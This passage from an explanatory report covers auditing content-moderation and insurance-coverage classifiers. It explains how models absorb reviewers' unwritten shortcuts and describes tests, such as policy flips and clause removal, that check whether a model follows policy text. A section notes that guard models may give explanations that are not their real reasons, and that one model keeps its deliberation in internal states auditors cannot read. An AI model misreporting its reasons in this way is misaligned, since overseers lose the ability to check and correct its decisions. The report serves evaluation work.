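The audit protocol that CMS proposed alongside it would have gone further. CMS would have selected up to 20 services per insurer and checked whether the criteria for each were public, based on current evidence and no stricter than traditional Medicare's. It would also have checked that the insurer's committee had approved the criteria before use and reviewed them every year.

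The protocol did include some individual decisions. CMS planned to read denial letters in live sessions on the insurer's own systems to check whether the insurer was using undisclosed criteria. If CMS found an improper criterion, the insurer would have had ten business days to count the denials that criterion had caused. But CMS didn't plan to decide the cases again, so if a faulty prompt made the insurer's model wrongly refuse scans for suspected fractures, the criteria would still have passed the audit.

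Scott says CMS dropped the protocol after public comments and industry complaints about duplicate audits. CMS may later add a review of internal criteria to its existing programme audits.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the platform complies with the Act, which is a different question from whether its decisions follow its own review policy. The two questions are closest in Article 16(6), which requires platforms to decide diligently and objectively on reports of illegal content.

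The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors must always test the internal controls the platform uses to stay compliant. They have to test compliance itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. Any sample must be representative, and the platform may not interfere with it. An auditor could sample 1,000 moderation decisions and judge them again, but the regulation doesn't require it.

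The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly checked procedures. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the audit reports that 19 companies published at the end of 2024. The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. Its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of users' reports, EY inspected "a submission". Holznagel found no sign of large-scale tests, such as sending a platform many reports and recording how it handles them.

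EY also skipped the duties that the Commission was investigating at Facebook, including Article 16(6) and parts of the articles on statements of reasons and complaints. The audit therefore left out much of what bears on individual decisions. EY argued that the investigation might produce evidence that EY didn't have. Holznagel replies that Article 37 makes no exception for duties under investigation, and that these duties most need an audit. His second point is hard to dispute. The regulation allows an auditor who can't reach a conclusion to say so and explain why, but that is a weak reason not to test at all.

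The five findings that Meta (2024) reported from its first audit concerned missing context in its ad library, a missing option in Facebook Dating, and missing breakdowns in its transparency report. None was about whether Meta had decided a case correctly.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, went ahead with its audit despite an open investigation and documented shortcomings in X's risk assessments. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed an industry group's guidance and withheld judgment on the duties under investigation, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

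BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives an opinion on X's "systems and processes". Of 75 requirements, BDO left 10 untested because of the investigation, again including Article 16(6). For another 14, X reported that nothing had happened to trigger them, so BDO looked only at how X had designed its processes. These 14 included the duty to act against users who frequently post clearly illegal content. BDO reached a positive conclusion on each of the remaining 51, in some cases with comments. Its overall opinion was negative only because of the 10 requirements it hadn't tested, so readers can infer little from that opinion about how well X moderates.

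Sekwenz and colleagues want auditors to judge samples of content themselves, in the languages of all the member states, but they haven't tried this in a real audit. The workload looks manageable, though. Reviewing 500 decisions in each of the EU's 24 official languages, with two people spending three minutes each on every decision, would take 1,200 hours. If the deviation rate in a language were around 8%, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, before any correction for the auditors' own mistakes.

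## How models learn reviewers' deviations from the policy

In the audit of version 7, about 30 of the reviewers' deviations looked like ordinary slips, and 70 followed the team's habit of looking for a price. If the platform trains a classifier on that team's decisions, the model will learn the habit but mostly not the slips. The habit may even get stronger, because the model can turn a shortcut that most reviewers take most of the time into a rule it applies every time.

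### Why random mistakes cancel out

Training adjusts a classifier to fit as many of the labels as possible, so its output for any group of posts that look alike to it ends up close to the majority decision for that group.

Reviewers might remove 85% of pill photos with captions like "20 each, collect today" and let 15% through because they are tired or click the wrong button. Nothing in the posts distinguishes that 15% from the rest, so the classifier learns to remove them all. Reviewers might also wrongly leave up 70% of pill photos with captions like "message me". The classifier can detect that these captions give no price, so it learns to leave such posts up.

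More labels help with the first kind of mistake and make the second kind worse. If reviewers decide independently, these are the chances that most of the labels on a group of similar posts are wrong:

| Labels | Each wrong 15% of the time | Each wrong 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 70% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 84% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 95% |

### A classifier that beats its reviewers and keeps their shortcut

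In a hypothetical set of 10,000 past decisions, 9,000 are ordinary cases in which reviewers err at random 15% of the time. The other 1,000 are posts that make an offer without giving a price. The policy bans these posts, but reviewers follow their shortcut and leave 70% of them up. One model learns the majority decision for each kind of case, and another follows the policy perfectly.

| | Reviewers | Majority model | Faithful model |
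|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the 9,000 ordinary cases | 7,650 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Right in the 1,000 shortcut cases | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Matches the policy | 79.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Matches the reviewers' past decisions | – | 83.5% | 79.5% |

The platform could truthfully announce that the majority model had halved its overall error rate, from 20.5% to 10%. But the model removes none of the posts that offer drugs for sale without naming a price, whereas 30% of them were removed before.

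The last row matters when the platform chooses between the two models. Both agree with the reviewers in 7,650 ordinary cases. In the shortcut cases, the majority model agrees with them 700 times and the faithful model only 300 times, so a team that selects by agreement with past decisions will wrongly pick the majority model. Engineers usually test a model on decisions they held back from training, but that doesn't help because those decisions contain the same shortcut.

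If s is the share of shortcut cases and q is how often reviewers take the shortcut in them, the majority model's lead in agreement is s(2q − 1). Here that is 0.1 × 0.4, or four percentage points. The rate of random error doesn't appear in the formula, so making reviewers more careful in ordinary cases would raise both scores without changing which model scores higher.

### When the example stops working

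The example assumes that the classifier can recognise the shortcut cases. If it receives only the photo, it can't tell offers with a price from offers without one. As long as priced offers are common enough, most of these look-alike posts have the right label, so the classifier removes both kinds. A model with less information can therefore follow the policy more closely, though it will probably make other mistakes.

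It also assumes that the 15% is random. An average can hide a group of posts that most reviewers get wrong, such as posts in Welsh, and the classifier would learn that pattern too if it could recognise the group. Even random mistakes don't always cancel out, because a large model trained for too long on too few posts can memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones, and repeat them on near-duplicates.

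Another assumption is that the system acts on whichever outcome is more likely. Many classifiers produce a score instead. If the score reflects how often reviewers removed similar posts, it will be about 0.85 for ordinary violations, 0.30 for offers without a price and 0.15 for permitted posts. A removal threshold of 0.25 would then give the right answer in every case. But the team couldn't find that threshold by comparing the model with past decisions, because lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces agreement with those decisions from 83.5% to 79.5%. To find it, the team would need a gold set that includes offers without a price.

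Finally, the majority model learns the shortcut only if reviewers take it more than half the time. At 45%, it follows the policy in every case, and at 55%, it gets every shortcut case wrong. The change would be less abrupt with real posts, which don't divide cleanly into two groups. Still, a small shift in reviewers' habits could reverse a model's decisions on a whole category of posts the next time somebody retrains it.

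### Goldberg, Dawes and models of expert judges

Psychologists studied this problem decades before platforms had classifiers. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to predict that person's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

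Goldberg then compared both sets of predictions with the diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their formulas averaged 0.31. In 25 of the 29 cases, the formula did better than the psychologist it modeled. Even when Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas did better in 72% of the comparisons.

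He argued that people get bored, tired and ill, so they judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula gives the same result each time. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes much of this random error. The average correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average was no more accurate.

Goldberg's equation separates inconsistency from mistaken weights:

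formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + a term for skill that no weighted sum captures

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum, 0.46. G is the correlation between the predictions of the judge's formula and those of the best weighted sum, on average 0.68. Rₛ measures how closely the formula reproduces the judge's own ratings, on average 0.77, and random error lowers it. Replacing a judge with a formula in effect raises Rₛ to 1 but leaves G unchanged. If all the judges give too much weight to the same score, that mistake lowers G, and each judge's formula repeats it. Replacing the psychologists with their formulas closed only 0.03 of the 0.18 gap between their average accuracy and that of the best weighted sum.

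Goldberg acknowledged this limit by quoting Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their decisions will also weight it wrongly.

Robyn Dawes stated the condition more exactly in a 1971 study of PhD admissions at the University of Oregon. He argued that a model can extract sound principles from inconsistent judgments if the deviations are "not systematically related to the variables the decision maker is considering" (quoted in *A case study of graduate admissions*, a 2013 summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect). The reviewers' price habit does not meet this condition, because whether a post names a price is one of the things they consider.

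In the Oregon data, the admissions committee's ratings of students had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, compared with 0.25 for a model of the committee (Dawes, 1979, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*). The 0.19 figure comes from only 23 students. Dawes also tried formulas with random weights, fixing only their direction so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. Their average correlation with the faculty's ratings was 0.39.

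This result weakens the idea that a model of experts succeeds by learning what they know. The committee's weights were apparently no better than random ones, and the model's advantage may have come only from its consistency. So if a classifier outperforms a platform's reviewers, the platform shouldn't take that as proof that the classifier has learned the policy they were trying to apply.

Goldberg and Dawes could check the judgments against a later diagnosis or rating. But a platform has no later outcome that would show whether "message me" was an offer under its policy, so it relies on its gold set.

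### Asking about facts and asking about violations

The question that labellers answer can also shift their labels in one direction. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each of two ways.

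One group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person had ticked at least one. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. This second group found fewer violations, although the two methods should logically give the same result. On average, the share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation was lower in the second group by up to 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

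The first group's ignorance of the setting doesn't seem to explain the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues repeated the factual questions with some context, for example telling people that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces, and the results still differed from the direct judgments. Collecting 20 labels per item didn't remove the difference either, because averaging can't cancel a tendency that most labellers share.

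The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and reported too many violations in all four settings. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For comments, training a small model on direct judgments instead of factual labels raised its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model raised it by only 2.1.

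The size of this loss depends on which labels are treated as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues used direct judgments, which gave models trained on them an advantage. A policy owner who wants reviewers to apply the three features literally might prefer the other set of labels. The experiment also used invented rules and online workers, who may behave differently from trained moderators.

For the pill post, a platform could ask labellers whether the photo shows a prescription drug and whether the author offers to hand it over. It could instead ask whether the post breaks the drug rule. If 60% of one group answer "yes" to both factual questions but only 45% of another group see a violation, the majority label will be "violation" under the first method and "no violation" under the second, and classifiers trained on the two sets of labels will disagree in the same way. The policy owner should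 choose the question deliberately and store its wording with the labels.

### Policy text and past decisions on Bluesky

A language model can apply a policy from its prompt without learning from the platform's reviewers. The September 2026 study by Majumdar and colleagues tested prompts with either Bluesky's policy or its past decisions and compared the results with the platform's own system. Two of the researchers judged each post, and a third settled disagreements.

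In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Bluesky's own system had flagged only 12% of those the researchers considered unsafe. Gemini 3.5 found 67% with either the full policy or the best set of past decisions, and slightly more than half of its flags were correct. When Gemma 4, a model with publicly available weights, was given past decisions instead of the policy text, it found 92% of the unsafe posts rather than 67%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 42% to 31%.

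These results don't show whether models pick up a platform's deviations from its policy when given its past decisions. The best prompts contained ten typical posts for each label that Bluesky had applied, plus ten harmless posts from verified organisations. They included none of the unsafe posts that Bluesky had failed to flag, so the models couldn't copy that failure from the examples. The high proportion of violating posts may have encouraged the models to flag too much. The researchers also put the decisions in the prompt rather than training on them, and a model trained on thousands of labels could behave differently.

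The study is more useful as evidence about selecting models by their agreement with past moderation decisions. One set contained 1,000 posts that Bluesky hadn't flagged but that closely resembled posts it had. The researchers judged 34.6% of them unsafe. With the full policy, Gemini found 87% of the unsafe posts, and 80% of its flags were right, so it agreed with the researchers on about 880 posts. It would have agreed with Bluesky's record on only about 620, while a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with that record on all 1,000.

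The researchers selected these posts to find what Bluesky misses, so the contrast would be much smaller in ordinary traffic. They also had no labels from expert moderators and no access to Bluesky's confidential rules for human reviewers, so some of the apparent misses could be correct decisions under those rules.

Putting the policy in the prompt may not undo what a model has learned in training. Llama Guard is a safety model trained on a fixed list of harms. On the random posts, it scored 0.14 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe posts found with the share of flags that are right. Its score rose only to 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, while the general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. A platform that trains a model on its reviewers' decisions and later adds the policy text could have a similar problem.

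### When reviewers follow the model

Once a classifier is in use, its suggestions can influence the decisions used to train the next one. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example now see the majority model's suggestion, accept it without thinking half the time, and otherwise decide as before.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ordinary cases | 15% | 7.5% |
| Shortcut followed in shortcut cases | 70% | 85% |
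| Decisions that match the policy | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| Decisions that match the model | 83.5% | 91.8% |

The reviewers now make fewer mistakes overall and agree more with the model. But they remove only 15% of the offers without a price, half as many as before, and the next classifier will train on those decisions.

If reviewers come to see the new pattern as normal and would take the shortcut 85% of the time even without a suggestion, the next round raises the figure to 92.5% and the one after that to about 96%. How fast it rises in practice depends on how often reviewers defer to the model.

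The same process can also correct a habit. If reviewers had taken the shortcut only 40% of the time, the classifier would have learned the policy, and its suggestions would have reduced that rate to 20%. The loop strengthens whichever practice is more common, so the platform should find out which one that is before it shows reviewers any suggestions.

Sometimes a decision also prevents anyone from learning that it was wrong. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who thinks certain customers tip badly, serves them less attentively and then gets the small tip he expected. Similarly, if an insurer's model recommends refusing a knee scan and the patient gives up, nobody sees the torn ligament that would have shown the refusal was wrong. If a platform's engineers use posts that a model cleared without review as examples of permitted content, they are training the model on its own decisions.

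To break the loop, the platform can send a random sample of all cases, including those the model would clear, to reviewers who don't see its output. It can then train and test models on these decisions, or at least compare them with the other decisions. This keeps the model's influence out of the sample, but the sample will still reflect the reviewers' original price habit, which only an audit against the policy would reveal.

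### Good judgment that the policy lacks

Experienced reviewers may share a deviation because they have noticed something the policy's writers missed. Perhaps most people who write "message me" under a photo of pills are asking about side effects, and the reviewers know this from hundreds of replies. Dawes found that people are good at knowing what to look for, even if they combine the information badly. Balagopalan and colleagues don't think their more lenient labellers were obviously wrong. Those labellers may have given the benefit of the doubt because a false finding of a violation can harm somebody. On this view, a model that learns from reviewers preserves knowledge that a literal reading of the policy would lose.

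This is a good reason to study shared deviations before trying to eliminate them, but it doesn't justify leaving them hidden in the training data. Reviewers can share prejudices and shortcuts as easily as insights, and a classifier learns all of them in the same way. The reviewers in the example still removed 30% of the offers without a price, perhaps because some looked obviously commercial. The majority model removes none of them, so it may not reproduce the discretion that made the reviewers' habit reasonable.

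If the reviewers' habit is sound, the policy owner should openly add it to the policy, so that users can learn the rule and auditors can check decisions against it. If the judgment behind the habit is hard to put into words, the owner can give reviewers explicit discretion over a narrow class of cases. The existing policy applies until the owner makes one of these changes.

### Medicare's limit on shifting criteria

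Medicare Advantage insurers have less freedom to let a model pick up unwritten rules. In *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers on 6 February, CMS said that they could still use algorithms or AI in coverage decisions, but that each insurer remained responsible for making sure the tool complied with the coverage rules.

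CMS added that an insurer may use such a tool only to ensure "fidelity with the posted internal coverage criteria". Because those criteria are "static and unchanging", the insurer may not use AI to shift them over time. It also may not use AI to apply other internal criteria that it hasn't made public and supported with evidence. An insurer's committee has to review its policies every year, so the sensible reading of "unchanging" is that the criteria change only when the insurer adopts and publishes a new version.

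The worked example shows how a model could break this rule without anyone intending it. An insurer's posted criterion requires six weeks of physiotherapy before a knee scan but doesn't say how recent it must be. Some reviewers still refuse requests if the patient finished more than a year ago. In January, reviewers refuse 45% of these requests, and a classifier trained on their decisions recommends approval. By June they refuse 55%, and the retrained classifier recommends refusing them all. The insurer now has a one-year limit that its committee never approved and patients can't find on its website.

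A qualified professional still has to review each refusal on medical grounds, but that is a weak safeguard if the professionals share the habit. CMS also said that an insurer must base its decision on the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, and may not substitute a result from a larger data set. This doesn't clearly rule out a model trained on past decisions, because the model can still use the patient's own notes as input.

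The memo doesn't prescribe a test for whether a tool has shifted the criteria. An insurer that cited its classifier's high agreement with reviewers as evidence would be making the wrong comparison, because in June the classifier agrees with most of their decisions on these requests by enforcing the unpublished limit.

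## Testing whether a model follows the policy text

An insurer or a platform can't tell from a model's accuracy on ordinary cases whether the model follows the written policy, because most of those cases can be decided correctly without it. A post offering painkillers at 20 dollars a pill breaks the platform's drug rule, looks harmful to people who have never read the rule, and resembles thousands of posts that reviewers have removed. A model could judge the post correctly by reading the policy, by applying a general notion of harm, or by copying past decisions.

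Suppose the drug rule and a general notion of harm give different answers on 3% of posts. One model applies the rule but misinterprets 5% of posts, so it is 95% accurate. A second model applies the general notion of harm instead, so it gets that 3% wrong. It also errs on 1% of the rest, which makes it 96% accurate, and it looks slightly better. Then the committee adopts a new version that reverses the right answer on another 10% of posts. The first model is still 95% accurate, while the second drops to about 86%.

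To tell such models apart before the policy changes, the platform needs cases on which the text and the shortcuts lead to different answers. There are four ways to get them, and a model can pass each test for the wrong reason:

| Test | What a model that follows the text does | How another model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Change the policy, keep the case | Changes its answer when the right answer changes | It reacts to a stricter or milder tone |
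| Remove only the violated clause | Stops finding a violation | It permits nearly everything |
| Reword or reorder the policy | Gives the same answer | It ignores the policy |
| Pick cases on which experts and past reviewers disagree | Agrees with the experts | It is simply stricter, or more lenient, than the reviewers |

### Changing the policy and keeping the case

A small change works best in a policy-flip test. For example, a patient whose notes record five weeks of physiotherapy doesn't meet an insurer's six-week condition for a knee scan, but she does if the insurer changes "six" to "four" in the prompt. A model that answers from a fixed opinion about knee scans can't get both cases right.

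*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark of this kind for images. Each of its 28 policies covers one of seven risk categories, such as violence or privacy, in one setting, such as social media or a school. For example, the social media policy on violence allows a photo of a toy lightsaber, but the school policy bans it. Each of the 2,000 questions pairs one of 265 images with seven policies, one per category, and the right answer is "block" if any of the seven bans the image. All but three of the images should be blocked in some questions and allowed in others.

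To produce the reference answers, three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a toy weapon, with disagreements settled by majority vote. Code then applied the policies to those facts.

The benchmark's flip score uses pairs of questions about the same image and risk category whose correct answers are opposite. A pair counts only if the model gets both right. If the correct answer is "block" for three questions and "pass" for two, they form six pairs. A model that blocks the image every time gets three of the five questions right but none of the pairs. The final score is the average share of correct pairs across all groups of questions with the same image and risk category.

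Half of the questions use 12 policies that Song and colleagues held out when they trained PolicyShiftGuard, their own guard model (a model that checks content against safety rules). These are some of the results on that half, in percent, with F1 defined as in the Bluesky study.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Flip score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0 | 91.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
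| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 69.9 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5 | 27.0 | 11.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.3 | 54.7 | 2.2 |

Answering every question at random would get about 25% of the pairs right. GuardReasoner does far worse because it mostly gives the same answer whichever policy applies. Song and colleagues conclude from its average F1 of 59.2 over both halves that such models can often detect risky content. That seems generous, because half of the right answers are "block", so a program that blocked everything would have an F1 of 67.

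The paper gives no flip score for people. On the policies used to train PolicyShiftGuard, people were 88% accurate. Someone who is 90% accurate and makes mistakes independently would get both answers right in about 81% of pairs, so even the best model probably still falls short of people.

PolicyShiftGuard's lead in flip score is good evidence for its training method, though its developers ran the test. They trained it on pairs in which one policy permits an image and another bans it, and penalised it unless the ban made it more likely to choose "block". Without that penalty, its average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. But Gemini was more accurate on the held-out policies. Those policies also cover the same seven categories in the same format as the training policies, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would follow a long policy written by lawyers.

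Training a model on a single policy can make it fail under others. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a smaller benchmark, SafeEditBench, by using an image editor to remove the offending detail from unsafe pictures, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled about 60 pairs of originals and edits under five policies, from very permissive to very strict. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the most permissive policy, under which every image was safe, it classified everything as safe and scored zero on the other four.

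Piao and colleagues also say that models do well under conventional policies and badly under counterintuitive ones. Their results only partly support this. The unmodified model they started from had an F1 of 37 under one of the two conventional policies and 70 under the strictest and most counterintuitive one. Comparing scores across policies is also risky because F1 tends to rise with the share of violations, which differs between them.

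A decision that changes when the policy changes doesn't prove that the model used the right clause. If the new version sounds harsher throughout, the model may just have become more cautious. As a control, the platform can tighten an unrelated clause, such as one on alcohol, and check that the model's decisions on drug posts stay the same.

### Removing only the violated clause

Clause removal is a narrower policy-flip test. The tester takes a case that breaks one rule in a list, deletes that rule and leaves the others. If no remaining rule covers the case, the right answer changes to "safe".

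Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran this test on three models in *LPG* before building their own guard model, the Latent Policy Guardrail. After the researchers deleted the rule, Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, correctly switched to "safe" in 64% of cases. A version of it that writes out its reasoning first did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36%, still reporting a violation in the rest.

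The 64% may overstate how well Qwen3-4B follows the policy. Its accuracy and F1 imply that, with the full policy, it correctly flagged violations in only about 7% of all test cases, compared with 21% for the reasoning version and 18% for DynaGuard. A model that rarely flags anything will often label cases "safe" after the deletion too, and some of its "flips" may be cases it had already labeled safe before the deletion. The reasoning version's 82% is more convincing because that model found about three times as many violations with the full policy.

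The researchers conclude that specialised training has eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. That is plausible, but they compared it only with smaller models, not with its own base model. All three results also depend on the benchmark listing every rule that a case breaks. For example, if the tester deletes the ban on selling drugs but leaves a ban on "illegal goods", a model that still flags the pill-bottle post is correct, because the post breaks the remaining rule.

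A platform can guard against both problems by also deleting an irrelevant clause. A model that follows the text should find no violation when the drug rule is deleted, but should still find one when only the alcohol rule is deleted. A model that permits everything fails the second test. The policy must also state what happens when no rule applies, or the right answer after the deletion may be unclear.

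### Rewording and reordering

Li and colleagues also compared each model's decisions with the rules in their original order, in reverse and in a random order. The order shouldn't matter in a plain list of bans. Consistency ranged from 66% for GuardReasoner-3B to 89% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. GuardReasoner's accuracy rose by more than six points, so a tester who looked only for a drop in accuracy would have missed its inconsistency.

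When a test rewords the policy, somebody has to confirm that the new text means the same as the old, as in the experiment on safety judges described earlier. The platform again has to allow for noise. Reordering the rules can also change the policy's meaning, for example if the policy says that the first matching rule applies.

This test can expose a model that depends on layout, but it can't show that a model follows the policy, because a model that doesn't use the text at all would also give the same answers under every wording. Consistent answers are therefore informative only alongside a flip test.

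### Cases on which experts and past reviewers disagree

The first three tests can show that a model relies too little on the policy text, but not what it relies on instead. Training a model on reviewers' decisions makes it more likely to learn their habits. If the platform suspects this has happened, it should collect cases where policy experts and past reviewers reached different decisions.

The test needs both kinds of disagreement between experts and reviewers. Suppose the platform collects only 100 posts that reviewers left up and experts would remove, mostly offers without a price. A model that removes everything agrees with the experts on all 100. The platform therefore also needs 100 posts that reviewers removed and experts would leave up, such as a patient's photo of a prescription with the price visible. A model that removes everything then agrees with the experts on half of the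 200, as does a model that leaves everything up.

The Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues included half of this test, using posts that Bluesky hadn't flagged and the researchers judged unsafe. Gemini found most of them, but a model that was merely stricter than Bluesky would have too.

A model that applies a general notion of harm may also match the experts' decisions by chance, because an offer of pills looks harmful whether the pills are sold or given away. The most useful test cases are those where the policy differs from both common sense and past practice, such as a ban on giving away sealed insulin. As in any audit, the experts should decide these cases without seeing the reviewers' decisions.

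### Training a model on contradictory policies

*CoPE*, a model with 9 billion parameters, was trained using the idea of the flip test, to make reading the policy the only way to get the right answer. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech and drug sales, its developers wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more lenient variants. In some subjects they then made smaller changes to each, such as dropping one group from the list of protected groups. They labelled the same posts under all the variants, so the training data contain identical posts with opposite labels, which a model can't fit if it has learned only what hate speech usually looks like.

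This works only if each policy is specific enough to decide its cases. Suppose one policy bans "irresponsible posts about medicine". The labellers have to use their own sense of what is irresponsible, and a model with a similar sense can match their labels without paying much attention to the text. Training on such examples rewards the model for neglecting the policy, which is the habit the training is supposed to remove. A policy that bans "any proposal to hand over a prescription drug, with or without payment" gives the model a definite criterion to apply.

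To find ambiguous wording, the developers had a language model paraphrase each draft. An automated labelling tool applied both versions to the same posts, and people examined only the posts whose labels differed. They revised the draft and repeated the process until the two sets of labels had an F1 of at least 0.9 against each other. The paper describes this threshold as agreement among humans, but the reported procedure compares machine labels. It would not detect a phrase that the tool misapplies in the same way under both wordings.

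The resulting model had an F1 of 91% on the developers' own hate speech test, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Both scored 84% on an outside benchmark. The model scored only 73% on harassment, and the developers don't know whether the data or the subject caused the lower score. They tested it on posts and policy variants that it hadn't seen in training, which is a fair way to test how well it reads a policy. However, they don't report how often it judged the same post correctly under two opposing policies.

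Some models decide cases without being given the policy. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn a policy into scored examples, then trains a small filter on them. The filter agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, and it ran 5 to 100 times faster than models that read the policy for every case. But it needs retraining whenever the policy changes, as the older classifiers do, so a flip test would have to compare two filters, one for each version.

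With a model of this type, the tester can also change the case. For example, the insurer whose classifier may have learned an unpublished one-year limit on physiotherapy can copy a request, change the treatment date from 14 months ago to 10 months ago and leave the rest of the notes alone. The posted criterion doesn't mention a time limit, so the recommendation should stay the same. If it changes from refusal to approval, the classifier is applying an unpublished time limit.

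### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these tests need a correct answer for each case, but published benchmarks don't always have one. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules and found several kinds of faults.

In one tax benchmark, the form requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is negative. The program that calculated the reference answers left out the step of entering zero. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387, while following the form gives a tax bill of $703, so the benchmark marked a model that followed the form as wrong. Correcting this step changed 27 of 300 reference answers and cut one model's lead over another from 14 cases to 4.

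Sometimes the scoring software was at fault. One scorer deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly 26 million dollars and rejected it. When Xiao and Cai fixed that fault and the handling of zero, then rescored the same responses, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, depending on the model. Another scorer left out questions for which a model gave no readable answer. Counting those questions as failures lowered one model's score from 58% to 47%.

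Identical inputs can also have opposite labels. Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of such records in the test set of PolicyGuardBench, which covers policy violations by AI agents. Any model that gives identical inputs the same answer must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels, or about half a percent. Small leads on the benchmark are therefore weak evidence, including the 0.8 points over DynaGuard-4B that Li and colleagues report, possibly on a different release.

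Xiao and Cai chose the benchmarks deliberately and examined many of them only in part, with help from models and without domain experts. Their examples show that these faults exist, but not how common they are. They also rejected one of their own proposed corrections as a false alarm, which is a good reason to have a second person check any supposed error in an answer key.

PolicyShiftBench isn't among the nine, but its published policies contain a similar problem. Its general social media policy on nudity blocks exposed genitals except in art, sport and certain cultural contexts, but also lists medical and educational content as allowed. The benchmark's code returns "block" for an anatomical photo, though a careful reader could defend "pass". It is unclear how many of the 2,000 questions depend on conflicts like this, but a model could lose points on them by reading the policy closely.

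### Why a model's stated reason is weak evidence

Tests are needed because a model's explanation for removing a post may not be the real reason. For example, the model might write, "The user proposes to hand over a prescription drug, which the policy prohibits." This could be true, but the model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, and it could write the same sentence if it had removed the post because the post resembled earlier removals.

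Training can widen the gap between a model's stated reasons and its decisions. Li and colleagues needed written reasoning to train their guard model, so they gave a larger model the correct verdict and had it write a justification. This keeps the reasons consistent with the labels, but the examples show how to defend a known answer rather than how to find one. The finished guard outputs only a verdict and the numbers of the violated rules. Its deliberation takes place in ten internal states that the model never turns into words, so an auditor can't read it.

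Reasoning before answering often improves the answer, as the rise from 64% to 82% in the clause-removal test suggests. But a written argument can influence a decision and still omit the deciding factor, such as the missing price. A model can also make better decisions without writing out its reasons. Song and colleagues' 7B model averaged an F1 of 64.6 when trained to write out its reasoning, compared with 76.9 for the version that gave only short answers.

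An example from Piao and colleagues shows how little an auditor can infer from a model's explanation. Under a policy that allowed guns in museum displays, a guard model rejected a photo of an antique revolver on display, and its explanation was that the image had no educational content. The model may have misread the photo, or it may reject every photo of a gun and generate a reason to match the decision. Running the same photo under a policy that allows all guns would help distinguish these possibilities.

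The same approach works for any reason that cites a clause. If the model cites the ban on giving away drugs, the auditor deletes that ban and runs the case again. If the model still removes the post, and no other clause covers it, the decision didn't depend on the cited clause. If the model now permits the post, the explanation has some support. Unchecked explanations are still useful for spotting misread facts and deciding which cases to test first.

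A correct outcome doesn't mean the reasoning was correct either. Xiao and Cai found that a reference program for a tax case counted the taxpayer's father twice and left out the taxpayer. The total was still right because the two mistakes cancelled out.

### Running the audit

A platform or insurer could run the tests in this order:

1. **Check the answer key.** Two policy experts decide every case separately under every version of the text, and the platform keeps only the cases on which they agree. Someone also feeds the scoring software a few answers that are known to be right or wrong.
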